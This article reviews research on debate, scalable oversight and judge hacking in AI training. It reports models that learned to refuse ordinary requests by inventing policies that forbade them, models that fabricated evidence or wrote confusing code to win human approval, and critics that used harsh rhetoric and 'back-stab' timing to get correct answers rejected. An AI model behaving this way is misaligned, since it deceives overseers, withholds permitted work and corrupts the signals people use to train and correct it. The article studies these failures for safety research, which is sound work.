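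All of those debates had one speech per side. The researchers concluded that any benefit of debate training would probably appear only in longer debates, where the models could respond to each other, or with more capable models. In the later paper, debate training also beat consultancy training with one speech each, so longer debates aren't necessary for a benefit.

A more likely reason is how the researchers varied the models' skill. In the preliminary experiment, they compared four models, one based on Llama 2 and three on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The models also differed in their fine-tuning data, and only one had been through DPO. The researchers ran each model with four best-of-N settings, which made 16 debaters. A larger model or better fine-tuning data improves speeches in any format, so accuracy should rise in both debate and double consultancy.

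In the later experiment, every checkpoint came from the same Llama 3 model. Within each format, the checkpoints differed only in how much DPO they had received, so the trends could show what each kind of training contributed. The researchers had also changed the starting model, the DPO loss and the amount of data from the earlier experiment, so it is not certain which change mattered most.

In both experiments, models quoted more after debate training. In the preliminary experiment, the researchers also checked whether the quotations were relevant by showing them to GPT-4 without the surrounding argument. GPT-4 identified the answer they supported only 59–72% of the time. It was most accurate with quotations from the DPO-trained model, but the researchers considered the difference too small to emphasize.

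### How far the result extends

The experiment covers only one task, which suits debate unusually well because debaters can help just by showing the judge more of the story. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in earlier reading experiments shrank when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

The judge was also far more capable than the debaters and could probably see through many of their bad arguments, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are less capable than the models they oversee. Such a judge would miss more bad arguments, and the debaters would be better at hiding their mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might use *obfuscated arguments*, which are chains of reasoning so long and complicated that an honest opponent cannot briefly and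 clearly explain where they go wrong. The experiment offers little evidence about this danger because its debater was an 8-billion-parameter model that misread its own quotations.

No people judged the trained debaters. The judge was a model trained to imitate human verdicts on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, which were more varied and fluent than the trained debater's. Human judges might have lost patience with the debater's repetition or noticed its false claims about quotations, but they might also have been misled by things that did not mislead the model judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says current models are not very good at judging or debating, and expects debate to need a lot of human feedback and as much investment as RLHF receives.

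Michael also points out that the goal is to train models that give more accurate answers themselves, and that a more accurate supervisor is only part of this. NYU's method could not test whether models' answers became more accurate, because the researchers assigned every answer.

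## Training a single model to convince its judge

NYU's consultants argued for assigned answers, so training could only make them more persuasive. Google DeepMind's later debate experiments used judge-only training as a baseline, and a model trained this way can also learn to answer correctly more often. Whether it becomes more persuasive or more accurate seems to depend on its ability to find the right answer and on which wrong answers its judge will accept.

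### People who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a QuALITY story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark.

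People could not score every output during training, so the researchers used automatic rewards instead. For reading, they tried a reward model trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with a person's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

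The researchers then hired 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 computing and engineering students for the programming task. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

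| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators judged fewer than half of the answers correctly. Their error rate rose much more than their approval rate, which suggests that correct answers also became harder to recognise. Assuming correctness stayed exactly the same, the evaluators wrongly accepted about 11 more of every 100 answers and wrongly rejected about 5 more.

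After training, the reading models made up more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves when they defended wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often.

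### Models that could not have known the answer

The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all. In a rerun of the original set-up, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

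Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many training systems cut long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long text. The second point is reasonable, since scalable oversight is meant for cases where the judge cannot check the facts. But in those cases the model also has more knowledge than its judge, whereas this model had been given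 little of the story. The reading results show what happens when a model can improve only its persuasion, so they are not evidence that a model would favor persuasion when it could find the right answer.

The programming result is more reliable because the code cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions. But the code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the evaluators.

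*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of persuasion that doesn't depend on this code, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and where it did, the models' claims became less accurate. However, the models' task was to change people's opinions, not to get an answer marked correct.

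### Wrong answers that several AI judges accept

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern with an AI judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It then learned through DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. On the test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

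The accuracy was so low because Zhou told the model to answer without working through the problem first. This was deliberate, since a judge can overrate a model only where the model is wrong. Let *q* be the share of answers that are correct, and let *a* and *b* again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

acceptance rate − *q* = (1 − *q*)*b* − *q*(1 − *a*) ≤ 1 − *q*.

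The judge overrated the model by 74 percentage points, close to the maximum of 79 for a model that is right 21% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason, they started at 76–88% accuracy and the judge overrated them by only 9 to 13 points.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after. Acceptance rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Training against that panel made the problem worse because the model learned to satisfy all three judges. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, then accepted 85% of the wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also reports that training against several evaluators first improved accuracy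 on GSM8K and then reduced it, even as the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before deciding cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. But the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it had little need of the model's answers. On harder programming problems, the same instruction made a small judge slightly easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy therefore works best on questions the judge can already answer, while debate is meant for questions it can't answer alone.

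### When a second judge agrees

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues studied open-ended requests such as essays, where no answer key exists. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as correct and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then trained other models against one small judge at a time.

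Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. The judge's scores climbed towards 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, especially after 700 to 1,000 updates, so the training appeared to have worked.

Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a trained Llama-3.1-8B model and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. Even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target this strategy, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rewarding it.

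The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which came from the same company but had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The trained model scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs, reached 86% on them with similar tricks. The two other models that Liu and colleagues trained against the reasoning judges did not do as well on the benchmark, so an exploit will not always carry over.

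This supports the doubt about Arnesen and colleagues' test with GPT-4o as a second judge. A fall in the second judge's scores still reveals a trick that works on only one judge, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the model has improved.

Training can give a judge the same weaknesses as another model. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Models trained against these judges fooled only those judges, and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. A judge that learns to imitate a model's reasoning may therefore pick up that model's weaknesses along with its skill.

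Measuring how well a judge agrees with the standard would not have revealed any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but training against them had opposite effects on the scores gpt-oss-120b gave. Reading a few responses was far more informative, because it is easy to see when a response is a refusal instead of an essay. Zhou's arithmetic errors are harder to notice, and finding them requires known answers or someone to check the sums.

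### Which weaknesses training finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, but a model can learn to exploit only those it happens to hit during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which weakness a model would exploit first by multiplying two rates measured before training: how often the model produces a given kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it.

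Suppose the model writes 256 answers per update. A trick that appears in 4% of them and works 60% of the time earns about six rewards. A trick that appears in only 0.3% of them and works 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so the less reliable trick should spread first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven judges and 14 kinds of bad answer, ranging from meaningless symbols to text that merely asserts the answer is right. Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The product predicted the first exploit in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in six.

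Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained an exploit from any of the 14 categories, so the researchers planted the exploits through fine-tuning. Without planting, no exploit took hold within 300 updates. The experiment gives good evidence about which exploit comes first but little evidence about how often exploits arise in ordinary training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, probably because of how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores answers. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer scores about 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each of those scores about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only accepted answer in its group, so the update reinforces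 it strongly. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is mostly concerned with hard problems.

### The judge's ability or the gap

Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggest that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether hacking depends on this gap or mainly on the judge's own ability.

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against frozen judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. The study covers 12 pairings of model and judge, with two to four runs of each. Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap between judge and model is the judge's AUC minus the model's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds.

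To measure hacking, Wang tracked how many wrong answers the judge accepted. If $b_0$ is the share it accepted at the start and *b* is the share it accepts now, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{b - b_0}{1 - b_0}$$

One judge accepted about 27% of wrong answers at the start of training and 86% by the end. That is an increase of about 59 percentage points out of a possible 73, so *h* was about 0.81.

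Wang chose two pairings to compare after some of the runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but before any with the 3-billion-parameter one. They contradict the idea that the gap sets the pace:

| | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 1.5B model, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Gap in the judge's favour | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Updates until *h* reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Average *h* late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

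The model fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner despite the larger gap, whereas it should have taken longer if a larger gap protected the judge. A second planned comparison found a difference in the same direction.

Across all 12 pairings, better judges tended to be fooled less by the end. The rank correlation between AUC and the final depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation for the gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. Neither measure clearly predicted how quickly hacking began. The judge's own ability probably matters more than the gap for how deep the hacking goes, but with so few pairings, Wang could not formally show that AUC was the better predictor of either depth or speed.

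Size is also a poor guide to a judge's resistance. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average *h* ended up at 0.37 for the Qwen family, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The study also hardly covers judges weaker than the model they train, the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it could solve about as many of the problems as that model.

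None of the pairings raised the model's accuracy on new problems by more than four points. With the weakest OLMo judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one. The judges therefore caused the smaller model's drop in accuracy, but not necessarily its failure to improve.

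Most of the exploits looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Such errors transferred to other judges less than they did in Zhou's experiment. Answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly did.

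### AI verdicts in place of human ones

Most debate training uses AI judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that human and AI judges can react quite differently to the same arguments. Both kinds of judge read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue but did not train them.

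People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79% (a difference that could be due to chance), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger AI judges gained less than people partly because they already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve.

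The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the figures partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions. Even so, an AI judge that is more accurate than people overall may be a poor substitute for them in training, where the reward depends on which arguments change the verdict.

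These debaters were not trained, so the study cannot show whether training against an AI judge would produce arguments that also mislead people. Wen and colleagues' programming task provides some evidence that training on automatic rewards can produce output that misleads people. The model was trained against only two simple tests per problem, yet some of its wrong programs passed every test the human evaluators wrote.

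## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: better answers and a misled judge

When a single model trains against a judge, the judge usually ends up accepting too many wrong answers. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) added a critic and trained both players on mathematics problems. The proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to get the judge to reject correct solutions.

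### Letting the proposer choose its answer

The experimenters at Anthropic and NYU chose the answers, so one debater always had to argue for a false answer and proposer accuracy had no meaning. Wells and colleagues wanted to measure proposer accuracy because it matters most to someone using the trained model. They hope to eventually train models that do alignment research, where the "answer" might be a plan for an experiment.

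Wells and colleagues used a single proposed solution, which the critic attacks and the judge accepts or rejects. They did not have both debaters propose solutions for the judge to compare, because models that were free to choose their own solutions often wrote essentially the same one, then agreed with each other or argued over details that didn't matter.

This guarantees a disagreement, but it leaves only the proposer with a free choice. Irving and colleagues intended free choice to ensure that neither debater would have to fool the judge to win. Here the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, so if the solution is right, the critic can win only by arguing for something false.

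### The models and the four training methods

Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model. They worked on competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. Each debater reasoned in private before writing its visible text, and Wells and colleagues limited every piece of writing to 768 tokens. The weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters. The weights of both judges stayed fixed.

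They compared four ways of training the proposer:

- **Judge-only training**, which they call consultancy and expected to do worst.
- **RLVR**, which they expected to do best.
- **Two-turn debate**, with a solution and a critique.
- **Four-turn debate**, which adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

Each update used 64 problems with eight debates on each, and 100 updates cost about $250.

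### Why each role needs its own average

The training algorithm uses each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward of a comparison group. For each problem, Wells and colleagues put the proposer's eight rewards in one group and the critic's eight in another.

Suppose the proposer wins 70% of its debates, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the two roles shared a group, the average reward would be 0.5. The proposer's attempts would have an average advantage of +0.2 and the critic's −0.2, even if both played as well as usual. The algorithm would tend to reinforce whatever the model wrote as proposer and discourage whatever it wrote as critic. These effects cancel out over enough samples, but they add noise in a batch of limited size. If each role has its own average, 0.7 for the proposer and 0.3 for the critic, the average advantage in each role is zero.

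This noise can seriously harm training. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Without a separate average for each role, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 updates. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a more extreme mistake stops learning altogether. If a program scores the same output in both roles of a zero-sum game and puts both scores in one group, the two updates cancel exactly.

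Separate averages leave another source of noise. The eight critiques in a group respond to eight different solutions, and because the game is zero-sum, the critic's advantage in each debate is the negative of the proposer's. A mediocre critique can therefore get a high advantage simply because the solution was bad. Kenton and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 experiment by comparing several critiques of the same solution.

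### Proposer accuracy rose in every run

All four methods raised the proposer's accuracy on problems held back from training. With the weak judge, accuracy under both forms of debate was between that of judge-only training and RLVR, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the strong judge, the methods barely differed. This judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, so a critic had little to add.

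The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues point out that the original model could already solve most MATH problems, and they think Wells and colleagues set a tight token limit to restrict it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into 768 tokens instead of learning to solve harder problems. That would also help explain why judge-only training worked with such a weak judge, since even a weak judge can detect that a solution is incomplete.

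### The critic learned to attack everything

Judge accuracy, however, fell sharply after the first 50 updates in four-turn debate with the weak judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The strong judge was almost perfect at the start, but the same thing happened to it, though more slowly and less severely.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It repeated that the solution was incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof", whether or not it had found a mistake. The weak judge seemed unable to resist this rhetoric.

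In the four-turn version, the critic also learned a trick that Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab". It said in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn. The proposer writes its rebuttal between those two turns, when there is nothing to rebut, so it cannot answer the attack.

Some of the rejections may be partly justified. A MATH solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, but the judge was told to assess the quality of the proposal. A solution limited to 768 tokens may well skip steps, so a complaint about an incomplete proof could sometimes be fair. Wells and colleagues considered the attacks spurious, but they also have doubts about the three verdicts they let the judge choose from and suspect that different instructions might reduce the problem.

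### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

The proposer learns from how its attempts compare with one another, so it can still learn when a critic makes the judge harsher on all of them. Suppose half of the proposer's solutions to a problem are right. At first, the judge accepts a right solution with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. After the critic learns to attack every solution, these probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.1.

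| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution accepted | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong solution accepted | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage of a right solution | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Advantage of a wrong solution | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 60% |

The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still does better than a wrong one, so each update still makes right solutions more likely. More generally, let *q* be the share of solutions that are right, and let *a* and *b* again be the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The average reward is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and subtracting it gives

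advantage of a right solution = (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

advantage of a wrong solution = −*q*(*a* − *b*).

The difference between the two is always *a* − *b*. In the example it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the proposer's learning signal is half as strong but still has the right sign.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training with an unreliable checker. They find that right answers take over if *a* − *b* is positive, wrong answers take over if it is negative, and neither is systematically favoured if it is zero. They confirmed this by training a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. When *a* − *b* is positive, its size mainly affects how fast the model learns.

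The kind of mistake also matters. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the most dangerous errors are wrong answers that the checker accepts and that the model can learn to produce. These can make training stall or collapse, while random errors mostly slow it down. When Rad and colleagues held *a* − *b* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were rejections of correct programs, 14.6 if most were acceptances of wrong ones, and 20.8 without errors. The proposer's training may therefore suffer more if the proposer makes the judge too lenient than if the critic makes it too harsh.

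However, a critic's attacks are not random. If they work better against some correct solutions than others, the proposer will learn to write the solutions that are hardest to attack, which may not be the ones most likely to be correct.

The signal can also become too weak to use. Suppose the judge either accepts or rejects each of eight solutions, four right and four wrong. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. This happens about 1% of the time if the judge accepts right solutions at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at 0.4, about 16% of the time with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and about 61% with 0.1 and 0.02. This fits with earlier evidence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the rewards strongly tracked how fast training raised them, but the reward model's accuracy alone did not.

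Judge accuracy can fall simply because the proposer improves. In the example, the judge is right 60% of the time when half the solutions are right. If the proposer improves until 90% are right and the judge stays just as harsh, judge accuracy drops to 36%, because the judge has more right solutions to reject. This effect cannot fully explain the drop in Wells and colleagues' runs, since the judge also became more likely to reject any given correct solution.

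A better proposer also gives the critic more reason to mislead the judge. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that defeats only the incorrect ones can win at most 10% of its debates. To win more, it has to get correct solutions rejected. The original model could already solve most of these problems, so this incentive was probably strong from the start.

A DeepMind experiment makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one run. Kenton and colleagues prompted a critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, but the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

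### Is a misled judge acceptable?

Wells and colleagues suggest that someone who cares only about answer quality might accept a dishonest critic. The mathematics supports this as long as *a* − *b* stays positive, but nobody can check this on questions without known answers. They propose occasionally testing the judge on questions with known answers. In such a test, it would be better to track *a* and *b* separately than to rely on judge accuracy, which can fall while the proposer is still learning well.

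The method is intended to make models honest, yet it also produced a dishonest critic. In self-play the same model fills both roles, so it learns to make unfounded accusations as well as to solve problems. Wells and colleagues would like to measure honesty directly but left this for later work, so it is unknown whether the model is also dishonest outside the critic's turns.

### No reward for honesty, and the last word

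Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gains from a rejection and never from being honest, and it always speaks last. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks, because neither feature depends on the particular debaters or judge.

The first proposed fix is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown this. If the same judge decides, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, and a judge swayed by emotional language may accept the claim.

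Their second proposal is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. Irving and colleagues had already suggested simultaneous turns as a way to remove any advantage from the order of play. Neither side would then have the last word, but a critic could still save its real attack for the final statement, where the proposer could not answer it. Irving and colleagues also proposed a simple test for such problems: ask the judge for its opinion after every statement. If the verdict still swings at the end, the debate has not settled the question. A debate with a critic that has learned to back-stab should clearly fail this test.

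Changing the prompt is unlikely to be enough. Wells and colleagues' instructions to the debaters already included a note about seeking the truth. Kenton and colleagues went further and told their critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction. Elasky and colleagues could let their critic agree with the proposer because they did not train it.

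The reward itself would have to change, which is also difficult. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic learned only slowly. This reward also requires the right answers during training, and debate is supposed to work without them. In their main experiment they instead limited the length of critiques, which makes it harder for the critic to overwhelm the judge but does not reward honesty.

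Wells and colleagues do not yet know whether such repairs can make the game reliable or whether blocking one trick will only lead the critic to find a subtler one. They are continuing this work, and one of their main aims is to improve the rules.

### One seed and no fixed critic

Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life" and do not claim that debate is better than the alternatives. Their plots show runs from a single random seed (one set of the random choices made during training), although their other experiments gave consistent results. They were partly aiming for a positive result and spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for judge-only training, so better prompts could account for some of debate's advantage over judge-only training. They also did not work very hard on the weak judge's instructions.

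They most wanted a control in which the critic stays fixed while the proposer trains. Without it, the runs cannot show whether the proposer benefited from an opponent that kept improving or just from having its solutions criticized. The best-of-N experiments by Arcadia Alignment suggest the criticism itself was what helped, since a prompted critic helped the proposer about as much as an optimized one. If that also holds in reinforcement learning, training the critic in these runs would have added little to the proposer's accuracy and caused most of the drop in the judge's accuracy.

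## Google DeepMind's test of whether a critic stops reward hacking

In the runs on MATH problems, the proposer's answers improved but the critic misled the judge. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a better result for the judge with stronger models and harder problems. They tested whether a critic can stop a proposer from learning to fool a frozen judge, and in their runs it largely did. Judge-only training raised the proposer's accuracy and then lowered it, while debate training raised it slightly higher and kept it there.

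### The models and the three training methods

Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, to play both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that anyone can use. The problems came from a private collection and were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Half were for training and half for validation.

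The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Because the judge was already this capable, the experiment is a fairly mild test of scalable oversight. But the trained model still had plenty to learn as both proposer and critic, so the researchers did not need to restrict its private reasoning to leave room for improvement.

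The researchers compared judge-only training, debate with one short critique, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the first two, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

Each player's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. For each problem in debate training, the researchers randomly picked either the solution turn or the critique turn. If they picked the solution, the model wrote several solutions and then one critique of each. If they picked the critique, it wrote several critiques of a single solution. Each solution's reward therefore depended on a single critique, without the averaging over many critiques that helped in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests.

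### A correlation that falls when the judge is fooled

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The MCC combines four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (true positives, *TP*) or rejects (false negatives, *FN*), and incorrect solutions that it accepts (false positives, *FP*) or rejects (true negatives, *TN*).

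$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \, N_{\text{right}} \, N_{\text{wrong}} \, N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

Each *N* is the total number of solutions of that kind. The result is +1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 on average if the judge tosses a coin. Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the result is high only when the judge does well on both right and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts everything, the formula becomes 0/0, and they show that zero is the sensible value.

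Suppose the proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, and then learns to fool the judge without solving any more problems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All solutions accepted | 75% | 93% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The two correlations come from

$$\frac{65 \cdot 20 - 10 \cdot 5}{\sqrt{75 \cdot 70 \cdot 30 \cdot 25}} \approx 0.63 \qquad \frac{68 \cdot 5 - 25 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{93 \cdot 70 \cdot 30 \cdot 7}} \approx 0.25$$

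The proposer's reward rises by 18 points, but its mathematics does not improve. The judge's accuracy is 73%, only three points above the 70% it would score by accepting every solution. The correlation shows the damage more clearly.

It is also closely related to the proposer's learning signal. Let *q* again be the share of solutions that are right, let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and let *p* be the share it accepts overall. Then

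$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The correlation has the same sign as *a* − *b*, so when it is positive, right solutions get more reward than wrong ones on average. In the example, *a* − *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.14. A critic that persuades the judge to reject right solutions lowers *a*, so the measure can detect hacking by either player.

One drawback of the correlation is that its value depends on the share of right answers, as Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*. If the judge in the "Before" column kept the same *a* and *b* while the proposer improved from 70% to 90%, the correlation would drop from 0.63 to 0.53 without any hacking. This hardly matters for the DeepMind runs, because the same calculation gives a drop of only 0.01 when the proposer improves from 65% to 75%.

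A more serious complication is that a better proposer makes subtler mistakes. The judge may then accept a larger share of the wrong solutions even though the proposer has learned no tricks. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking broadly, as any fall in the correlation during training. A falling correlation is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the reward rises while accuracy falls.

### Accuracy under the three methods

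In judge-only training, the reward kept rising, the correlation fell steadily, and accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then declined. In debate, the reward rose less, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing.

| | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only training | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Holds |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Holds |

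The researchers summarize the difference in peaks as the share of the *performance gap* that debate recovered. The gap is the distance between judge-only training and RLVR:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because judge-only training already achieved much of what RLVR did. If the model started at 65% accuracy, for instance, judge-only training at its peak gained 62% as much as RLVR, and debate gained 79% as much. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small and think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak.

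### Knowing when to stop

They are right, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can see only the reward. In judge-only training, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, so a developer watching it could not have told when to stop.

Researchers usually guard against this kind of problem by testing on held-out data to check whether a model has merely memorized its training examples. Here the tricks also worked on held-out problems, so the reward rose there too. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with a judge than with RLVR, which would have misled a developer who took a small gap as a sign of healthy training.

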